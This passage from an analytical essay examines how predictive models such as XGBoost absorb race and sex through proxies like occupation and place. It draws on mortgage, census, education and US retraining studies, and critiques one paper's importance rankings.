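Governments face a similar problem when they predict which unemployed people need help. According to IZA World of Labor (2021), some states have outlawed the use of variables such as gender, age and ethnicity in these models. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process* allows only "nondiscriminatory variables" for predicting who will use up their unemployment benefits, and these must include industry, occupation or both.

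Such a rule removes sex from the model but keeps one of the best proxies for it. Pope and Sydnor (2011) studied this problem in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, using data from the American system for profiling unemployed workers. They propose a method that eliminates proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a model that omits the contentious variables.

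In this method, an analyst first trains a model with the prohibited variable included, so that the other inputs don't act as proxies for it. The analyst then makes a prediction for each person under every possible value of that variable and averages the results, weighting each value by its share of the population. Two people who differ only in sex therefore get the same prediction.

The variant of the two-occupation example in which men do four points better within each job shows what this changes:

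| Model | Predicted success, job A | Predicted success, job B | Average gap between men and women | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and sex | 72% for men, 68% for women | 42% for men, 38% for women | 22 points | 0.0265 |
| Job only | 71.2% | 38.8% | 19.4 points | 0.0262 |
| Averaging over sex | 70% | 40% | 18 points | 0.0261 |
| Neither input | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0 |

Dropping sex widens the predicted gap between the jobs from 30 points to 32.4. The model predicts a higher score for job A because most of its members are men, which helps women in job A and hurts men in job B. Averaging over sex restores the 30-point gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing job as well would make the predictions equal but useless.

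However, averaging still leaves an 18-point gap between men and women, because it removes only the part of job's weight that comes from acting as a proxy for sex. The remaining gap comes from the real difference between the jobs. Anyone who thinks unequal treatment sorted people into those jobs will not consider averaging a full remedy.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test based on the same idea. An auditor trains the model with and without the protected trait and compares how much each version uses the suspected proxy. In the variant, the model uses job less once sex is available, so job was partly standing in for sex. In the original example, the gap between the jobs is 30 points whether or not the model includes sex, so the test finds no substitution, even though job reveals just as much about sex. So an input can absorb all of a variable's signal without the model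 using it as a stand-in for that variable.

Proxies can have large effects. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie found that nearly all the commonly used algorithms they tested on New York City's pretrial system disadvantaged Black defendants through variables correlated with race. Removing these effects substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

### Mortgage decisions

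*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) tested how well XGBoost reproduces a bias without the variable behind it as an input. In data on 2.07 million American mortgage applications from 2018, Tenev randomly changed some approvals of Hispanic or Latino applicants to denials, roughly doubling their denial rate, and trained a model on the altered decisions. The inputs included credit score, income, property value, state and county, but not ethnicity. The model denied an application if its output was above a cutoff, which was chosen to match the overall denial rate in the altered data.

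| | Denial rate, Hispanic or Latino applicants | Denial rate, other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Averaging over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |

The model without ethnicity reproduced most of the difference in denial rates, but this doesn't mean it could identify Hispanic applicants with similar accuracy. A cutoff turns small differences in estimated risk into different decisions, so the model only had to place more of these applicants just above the cutoff. The cutoff also kept the total number of denials at its inflated level, which may be one reason averaging didn't bring the rate back to 9.5%.

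In a second test, Tenev added the bias through place, by denying applications from the census tracts with the highest proportions of Hispanic or Latino residents. The model's only geographic input was the county, which is much larger than a tract, yet leaving out ethnicity again failed to remove the bias. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better. But this method requires the modeller to know which proxy carried the bias, and it discards any legitimate information the proxy contained.

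*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines whether flexible models affect racial groups differently because they recover race from other inputs. It compares traditional and machine-learning models of mortgage default and finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning models. Those models also produced wider differences in interest rates, which the paper attributes mainly to their flexibility rather than to the recovery of race.

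A more flexible model can have this effect without inferring anyone's race. Suppose the risk of default rises sharply below a certain income. A straight-line model underestimates the risk for people below that income, while a tree can place a split exactly there. The tree will then predict a higher average risk than the straight-line model for a group with a larger share of members below that income.

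The two mortgage studies are compatible because their models predict different things. In Tenev's first test, ethnicity itself changed the decisions, so the model gained accuracy by inferring it. When race adds little to predicting default once income and credit history are known, a model gains less accuracy by inferring it.

### A census column that reveals sex

Sometimes a single column reveals a demographic variable by definition. SHAP's *Census income classification with XGBoost* predicts whether people in old American census records earned more than $50,000 a year. One input, "relationship", describes each person's place in the household and includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which indicate sex. This input had a larger total effect on the predictions than capital gains did.

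The file contains 13,193 husbands and 1,568 wives among 32,561 people, so this column reveals the sex of 45% of them almost without exception. It also accounts for the difference in income between men and women:

| Share earning more than $50,000 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 44.9% | 47.5% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| All | 30.6% | 10.9% |

About 61% of the men are husbands, but only 15% of the women are wives. If women kept their own rates in the first two rows but had the men's mix of categories, about 30.6% would earn more than $50,000, the same as for men. The column can therefore absorb nearly all of the 20-point gap, although men have the higher rate in one of the two rows and women in the other. The category for people living as someone's child is mostly young adults, so the column also carries information about age.

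The file contains more than eight husbands for every wife, so these figures don't describe American couples in general. This imbalance is part of why sex and relationship overlap so much, and a model trained on a more balanced file might divide importance between them differently.

### Students with and without background inputs

Several education studies have trained models with and without demographic inputs. In *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues used four public datasets to predict student performance. Their demographic features include details such as nationality, school and parents' occupations as well as sex and age, so "background inputs" is a better name here. The "study inputs" record earlier grades and activity, such as time spent on coursework.

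They found that background inputs didn't improve the models as long as some study inputs were available. These are the results for XGBoost in a later extension of the work:

| Students | Measure | No inputs | Background only | Study only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian engineering students | Error (lower is better) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| Portuguese secondary pupils | Error (lower is better) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
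| Pupils mostly from Kuwait and Jordan | F₁ score (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| British distance learners | F₁ score (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the first and third rows, background inputs predict fairly well alone but add almost nothing when combined with the study inputs, which is the pattern expected from absorption. Cohausz and colleagues suggest that this is because a student's background has already affected their earlier grades and how much time they can spend studying.

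In the Portuguese data, a model with only background inputs did hardly better than one with no inputs, so there was little for the study inputs to absorb. When XGBoost had both kinds, the background inputs still received 26% of the importance, and the error rose slightly. This may partly be because 17 of the 26 columns described pupils' backgrounds, and each could gain some importance from chance patterns. A group of inputs can therefore have a substantial importance score without improving predictions.

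The researchers also compared predictions across groups by dividing the lowest group's average by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means the averages are equal. For the engineering students, the average ratio was 0.90 with or without background inputs. Dropping those inputs raised the ratio slightly for the distance learners, from 0.79 to 0.82. It rose more for the pupils from Kuwait and Jordan, from 0.42 to 0.59, but was still far from 1.

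The results for distance learners also show that a performance measure can miss an association. Background inputs alone gave the same F₁ score as predicting that everyone would pass. But when the model used only study inputs, the ratio between students with different levels of previous education was 0.65, so the groups differed substantially.

### What unchanged accuracy shows

If accuracy stays the same when an analyst drops race or sex and retrains the model, the variable adds little beyond the other inputs. The model's predictions may still differ across groups.

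When the other inputs fully absorb sex, the model reproduces the whole gap between the groups. Suppose sex adds nothing once the other inputs are known, and the model has learned the correct probability of success for every combination of them. Each woman's prediction is then her true chance of success given those inputs, so the average prediction for women equals their actual success rate, and the same holds for men. Dropping sex in the original two-occupation example therefore leaves the full 18-point gap in the average predictions.

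When sex adds information, dropping it can make the predictions more equal. In the variant, the average gap falls from 22 points to 19.4 because men and women in the same job get the same prediction, which is too low for the men and too high for the women.

Small changes in overall accuracy can also hide larger errors for a minority. If dropping race made every prediction wrong by four percentage points for a group that was 5% of the population, those errors would add only 0.00008 to the average squared error. Checking AUC within each group can miss such errors too, because it depends only on the order of the members' scores and doesn't change when they all rise or fall together. In Tenev's first test, dropping ethnicity lowered the overall AUC from 0.798 to 0.776 but left it almost unchanged among Hispanic or Latino applicants, at 0.625 and 0.626.

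Comparing average predictions across groups would reveal such a change, but this requires keeping race and sex in the records even when the model doesn't use them.

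## Race and sex in the US retraining study

The American retraining records include race, sex and age, so Jacobs and Canedy could publish success rates for each group as well as an importance ranking. Men and women succeeded equally often, so there was almost no sex gap for occupation to absorb. Black participants succeeded more often than white participants, and other inputs seem to absorb some of race's importance, but the published models aren't enough to tell whether occupation is one of them.

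### The records and the outcome

The paper, published in May 2026, covers more than 23 million periods of participation in programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main source of public money for retraining in the United States. About 4.5% of these periods included formal training. Most participants got less intensive help, such as job matching and career advice.

Jacobs and Canedy score each period with an index of pay and routine work:

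Index = 0.5 × change in wages − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

The wage part compares average quarterly wages in the three quarters before the programme with the four quarters after it, adjusted for inflation and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The routine scores are based on the participant's occupations before and after the programme, and are a proxy for how easily older kinds of computer technology could automate the work.

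Any index above zero counts as a success. Suppose a worker's wages fall from 0.60 to 0.52 on the rescaled measure, while routine mental work falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The index is −0.04 + 0.05 = 0.01, so this worker counts as a success despite the pay cut. About 27% of participants went back to the same occupation. Their routine scores didn't change, so they count as successes only if their wages rose.

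The index requires wages and an occupation code from both before and after the programme, so only 229,966 records, about 1%, are usable. These records are far from typical. In Mississippi 24% of records are usable, so the state accounts for about 36% of the usable records but only 1.5% of all records. Black participants make up about 40% of the usable records and 24% of all records. More than a third of the usable records involve formal training. People who left the programme without finding work have no later wages and are excluded, which is why Jacobs and Canedy expect their success rates to be too high.

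### The ranking and the absorption argument

They trained an XGBoost model on four fifths of the usable records and tested it on the rest, where its AUC was 0.791. These are the scores for seven of its 22 inputs:

| Input | Gain | Permutation importance | SHAP | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous occupation | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Previous industry | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Local workforce board | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3 |
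| Age | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Low income | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 21 |
| Sex | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 21 |

The order of the lowest-ranked inputs means little. The overall rank comes from averaging an input's ranks on the three scores. Race, sex and the population of the board's area have the same average, so they tie for 19th to 21st place, and the table lists all three as 21st. On permutation importance alone, race ranks 14th and sex 15th. For every input ranked 9th or lower on gain, the share of gain rounds to 0.02.

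Jacobs and Canedy warn against taking the low scores for race and sex at face value. They write that boosted trees "aggressively push aside correlated features", and that American workers are divided by occupation and place. Once the trees have split on a person's job and workforce board, race and sex add little further information. The same reasoning applies to age and education, although age ranks 7th.

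The two-occupation example shows that the mechanism is real. But the argument holds only if, in these records, there is a gap between groups, the demographic variable is linked to occupation or place, and that variable loses importance when occupation or place is added to the model. The paper supports the link only by citing segregation in the American economy and does not measure it in the records. National figures suggest that occupation predicts sex fairly well and that place predicts race better than occupation does.

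### The gaps between groups

Men and women both succeeded 58% of the time. Because the paper rounds to whole percentages, the true gap could be up to one percentage point. The 1.4% of participants who did not state their sex succeeded 67% of the time, but they are too few to affect a ranking much. A second version of the index uses the average routine score of a person's industry instead of their occupation, which makes about 48% of all records usable. With that version, men and women also have the same success rate, 48%.

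Success rates differed modestly by race, at 62% for Black participants, 56% for white and Hispanic participants, and 50% for American Indian and Alaska Native participants. They differed much more by age, from 75% at ages 15 to 19 down to 47% at ages 60 to 64.

To see how much race alone could help a model, take the published success rates and the number of records in each group:

| Group | Success rate | Share of successes | Share of failures |
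|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 62% | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| White, Hispanic or not recorded | 56–57% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| All others | 50–55% | 5.3% | 6.3% |

Suppose a model scores people only by the row they belong to, and compare a random success with a random failure, counting ties as half:

- The success comes from a higher row with probability 0.261 × (0.722 + 0.063) + 0.686 × 0.063 = 0.248.
- Both come from the same row with probability 0.261 × 0.216 + 0.686 × 0.722 + 0.053 × 0.063 = 0.555.
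- AUC = 0.248 + ½ × 0.555 = 0.53.

This figure is only an estimate from Jacobs and Canedy's tables, because they do not report it. Treating all eight categories separately also gives 0.53. The same method gives 0.50 for sex and 0.57 for age in five-year bands.

Race and sex would therefore be weak predictors of this outcome even in a model with no other inputs. Age has the largest gap of the three demographic variables and, as that would suggest, ranks well above the other two. These gaps can explain much of the ranking without any absorption by occupation or geography.

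A six-point gap may still matter to the people concerned, and it is too large to be chance in a sample this size. Part of it may come from how states keep records. If Mississippi supplied 60% of the Black participants in the usable records and 20% of the white participants, and people of both races succeeded 63% of the time there and 55% elsewhere, the overall success rates would be 59.8% for Black participants and 56.6% for white participants. That difference of 3.2 points, more than half of the gap, would appear even though both races did equally well in each place. The state column would absorb this part of the gap, but the cause would be Mississippi's unusually complete records, not the labour market.

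The published rates use weights meant to make the usable records resemble all participants. The study's code page, jcanedy's *Retrainability Index*, lists state and workforce board as inputs to the weighting model, but the paper's list omits them. The paper's check of the weights covers 39 characteristics, too few to include every state. Mississippi therefore probably still has too much weight in the rates. In the industry version of the index, which uses far more records from other states, the gap between Black and white participants is three points rather than six.

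### Where the credit for race went

The published SHAP scores allow a rough test of the third fact, the loss of credit. In a model with race as its only input, each group's SHAP value would be the log-odds of success in that group minus the average. For Black participants this is 0.49 − 0.30 = 0.19. Averaging the absolute values over all groups gives 0.09. The table compares such estimates with two of the paper's models. The smaller model uses only seven individual characteristics: previous occupation, previous industry, age, low income, race, education and sex.

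| Input | SHAP alone (estimate) | SHAP in the seven-input model | SHAP in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sex | 0.01–0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The estimates assume that the paper's SHAP values are in log-odds, as is usual for XGBoost classifiers. They are also based on each group's share of all records. Black and low-income participants make up a larger share of the usable records, and using those shares instead would raise the estimates for race and low income to about 0.12 and 0.14.

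Low income is a useful comparison for race because the two have similar gaps in success rates. Low-income participants succeeded 63% of the time and others 56%. Each input would have about the same importance score alone, but in the full model low income retains about half of that estimated score and race about a ninth. The other inputs evidently absorb more of the importance of race than of low income. This is the best evidence of absorption in the paper, although Jacobs and Canedy don't make the comparison.

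The study does not show that occupation absorbed the signal from race and sex. The paper calls the seven-input model a model of demographics and individual characteristics, but it still includes occupation and industry, which dominate it with SHAP scores of 0.67 and 0.48. No published model leaves them out while keeping race and sex. The drop in race's score from 0.09 to 0.04 could come from occupation, but education, age and low income were added at the same time and could explain some of it.

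The drop from 0.04 to 0.01 is better evidence because both figures come from fitted models. Race moves the predictions less once the model has the remaining inputs, as we would expect if place absorbed some of its signal. But along with the workforce board, the state and the local economy, the full model adds the programme year, employment status, type of training and funding stream, any of which could overlap with race. The funding stream separates, for example, programmes for young people from those for people who have lost stable jobs.

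A change this small also calls for some caution. The score for sex fell from 0.03 to 0.01 between the same two models, even though men's and women's success rates differ by less than a percentage point. Since SHAP scores don't depend on accuracy, race and sex may both have scored slightly higher in the smaller model because it fit noise. The permutation scores for race and sex round to zero in both models.

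Race accounts for 2% of the gain in the full model and 6% in the seven-input model. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average share per input also rises, from 4.5% with 22 inputs to 14.3% with seven. Race's share is a little under half the average in both models.

### Other reasons for occupation's lead

Occupation and workforce board might rank high partly because gain favours inputs with many categories. The records contain 582 previous occupations and 438 boards, compared with eight categories for race and three for sex.

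The number of categories doesn't explain the bottom of the ranking well, because low income has only two categories, fewer than race or sex, and still ranks eighth on gain. Occupation also leads by a wide margin on permutation importance. If Jacobs and Canedy calculated that score on the held-out records, which the paper doesn't specify, chance patterns in the training data could not explain occupation's lead.

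A more serious problem is that the previous occupation is both an input to the model and part of the outcome. Two of the three parts of the index subtract the routine score of a person's previous occupation from the score of their new one. People who leave one of the most routine occupations can therefore hardly get a worse score on these parts, and those who leave one of the least routine can hardly get a better one. In the paper's regressions, the two routine scores of the previous occupation explain 6% and 5% of the variation in the index.

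The inputs also include low income but not previous wages, so a person's occupation roughly indicates how much they used to earn. A cashier has more room for a raise than an engineer, and Jacobs and Canedy say that workers from low-paid, routine jobs have a higher ceiling for improvement. People also often enter retraining programmes after a temporary fall in earnings, which then partly reverses.

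Occupation could therefore rank first even if the mix of jobs were the same across races and sexes. Its high score shows that previous occupation predicts this index, but not how much of that information overlaps with race or sex.

### A logistic regression that points the other way

As a baseline, Jacobs and Canedy also fitted a logistic regression, which adds up one effect for each input on the log-odds scale. Unlike importance scores, these effects have a direction. With the other inputs held fixed, the model multiplies the odds of success for Black participants by 0.86. Near a success rate of 58%, that is a disadvantage of about four percentage points, whereas in the raw rates Black participants have a six-point advantage over white participants.

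If both figures are right, this is an example of Simpson's paradox. Black participants would come more often from occupations and places where people tend to succeed, but do slightly worse than others from the same occupation and place. This is plausible because low starting pay makes it easier to succeed on this index, so a higher success rate would partly reflect a worse starting point. Occupation and place would then be hiding a disadvantage rather than absorbing an advantage.

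There are several reasons to treat the reversal as a lead to follow up rather than a finding:

- The regression uses a different sample. Its test set has 26,582 records, of which 56% are successes, while the boosted model's has 45,994, of which 60% are.
- The raw rates are weighted, and the paper doesn't say whether the regression is.
- The paper gives no confidence interval for the coefficient.
- It doesn't name the group with which it compares Black participants.

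The missing reference group may matter least. The paper lists 20 coefficients in order of size, down to 0.12. If these are the 20 largest, the coefficient for white participants is between −0.12 and 0.12. The coefficient for Black participants is −0.16, so they would then have lower odds than white participants whichever group is the reference.

The boosted model doesn't seem to show the same disadvantage. A shift of 0.16 in the log-odds for Black participants would by itself give race a SHAP score of about 0.06 or more, but race scores 0.01 in the full model. The boosted model predicts better than the regression, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.724, and it can learn that an occupation leads to success in one state but not in another. A regression that only adds up effects can't represent this, so its race coefficient may include some of the difference.

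Jacobs and Canedy say the regression supports their ranking because occupation, industry, state and workforce board have the largest coefficients. This support is weak because each of those inputs has many categories but only one coefficient. The regression must therefore convert the categories to numbers, and the size of a coefficient depends on the scale of those numbers. In discussing a separate regression that predicts who receives training, they caution against comparing coefficients across inputs with different encodings.

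### Four conclusions people draw from a low rank

A reader who sees race or sex near the bottom of a ranking needs separate evidence for each of four possible conclusions: that it has no association with the outcome, that it adds nothing to the predictions, that it has no causal effect, and that the groups receive equal treatment. The retraining study offers much more evidence for some of these than for others.

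The ranking cannot establish that race and sex have no association with success. They share a rank, but the table of success rates shows a six-point gap between Black and white participants and almost none between men and women.

Eneye, Malla and Paudel (2025), in *LinkedIn Profile Characteristics and Professional Success Indicators*, make a similar inference about age. They used about 62,700 LinkedIn profiles to predict how many promotions each person had received. Age accounted for about 0.1% or less of the feature importance, and they suggest that demographic factors "play a minimal role in career advancement".

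Their most important input was the career progression rate, which is a person's promotions divided by the total time in their positions, so the outcome is part of the input. A model that also has a rough measure of how long someone has worked can multiply the two to recover the number of promotions, which helps explain why every model accounted for more than 97% of the variation. The progression rate, the length of the current job and total experience together accounted for over 99% of the importance. That left almost none for age, however closely it was related to promotions. Older people have had more years to be promoted, so age is likely to have some relation to promotions, but total experience would capture most of it.

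Eneye and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.001 between age and promotions, which would support their conclusion, but they appear to have printed importance scores in place of the correlations. The 0.001 matches age's importance score in their random forest, and several other correlations in the same passage match importance scores to four decimal places. The paper therefore gives no separate evidence about the association between age and promotions.

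The retraining ranking comes closest to supporting the claim that race and sex add no predictive value. When the boosted model also has occupation, place and the other inputs, race and sex barely change its predictions on average. But an average can hide a large difference for a small group. American Indian and Alaska Native participants make up just under 2% of the usable records. If the model predicted a success rate seven percentage points lower for them than for otherwise identical people, and treated all other groups alike, the SHAP score for race would still be only 0.01.

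The outcome and the other inputs also affect whether a demographic variable adds anything. In *Determinants of Starting Salaries for Filipino Graduates*, Aranes, Magpantay and colleagues (2026) used about 2,900 survey responses to predict which of four salary bands a graduate's first job fell into. Job role and industry dominated the SHAP rankings of all four of their models, as occupation and industry do in the American study. Gender still had a "moderate but consistent influence". One reason may be that they predicted the level of pay, while the retraining index measures a change from each person's own starting point. They also grouped jobs into standard codes, which may have left differences between men's and women's jobs that the gender variable could capture. They call for further research into pay disparities and do not interpret the score as a causal effect.

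Jacobs and Canedy write that the low importance scores for race and sex do "not imply an equitable or credentials-blind labor market". They deserve credit for this warning, which many papers with similar rankings omit. But it fits poorly with the start of the same section, where they say that success is associated with programme factors and local conditions "rather than participant demographics".

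Even equal success rates would not show equal treatment. The index compares people with their own past, so a group can start with lower pay, finish with lower pay and still succeed as often as any other. Pay levels do seem to differ, based on the U.S. Department of Labor (2024) models that adjust states' performance targets for the people they serve. In the models for the Adult, Dislocated Worker and Youth programmes, a larger share of women or of Black participants goes with lower median earnings after the programme. If women's share were ten percentage points higher, predicted quarterly earnings would be $64 to $332 lower, depending on the model. These three models don't cover Wagner-Peyser, the programme that accounts for about 80% of the retraining study's records. They also compare states rather than individuals, so they can't measure the gap between a man and a woman in the same programme.

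If employers refused to hire someone because of their race, that person would have no wages after the programme and so would be missing from the usable records. The full model also includes the type of training as an input, so it compares people who received the same kind. If staff steered women away from apprenticeships, which have a success rate of 71%, the score for sex would not reflect it.

The ranking does not support a causal claim about sex or race in either direction, and Jacobs and Canedy describe their model as predictive rather than causal. Sex may affect success through occupation, which the full model holds fixed, so the model leaves out that part of any effect. The logistic coefficient for Black participants has the same limitation, and the selection of records could bias it further.

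### Fits that would settle the claim

Other researchers could check the absorption claim. The U.S. Department of Labor's *National Performance* page offers the individual records for download, with demographics, services received and outcomes, and the study's code page describes how to build the index. The following fits, all on the same records and with the same split between training and test data, would separate the explanations:

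| Inputs | What the fit would show |
|---|---|
| Race, sex and age, each alone and then together | How much signal there is to absorb |
| Occupation and industry, with and without the demographic variables | Whether occupation absorbs that signal |
| State and workforce board, with and without the demographic variables | Whether place absorbs it |
| All 22 inputs, with and without race and sex | Whether race and sex add anything in the end |

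If race improves the predictions on its own and when the model includes occupation, but not when the model includes the workforce board, then place has absorbed the signal from race, and the part of the argument about job titles is wrong. If race stops helping as soon as occupation is included, that part is right. For sex, the first row might be enough, because if sex predicts nothing on its own, it has no signal for occupation to absorb.

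Two changes would make the results more convincing. Repeating the fits without Mississippi would show how far the racial gap depends on that state's record-keeping. Replacing the index with wage growth would keep the previous occupation's routine score out of the outcome and make it possible to use records with no occupation code after the programme. Workers from low-paid occupations would still have more room to improve, so the fits should include previous wages as an input.
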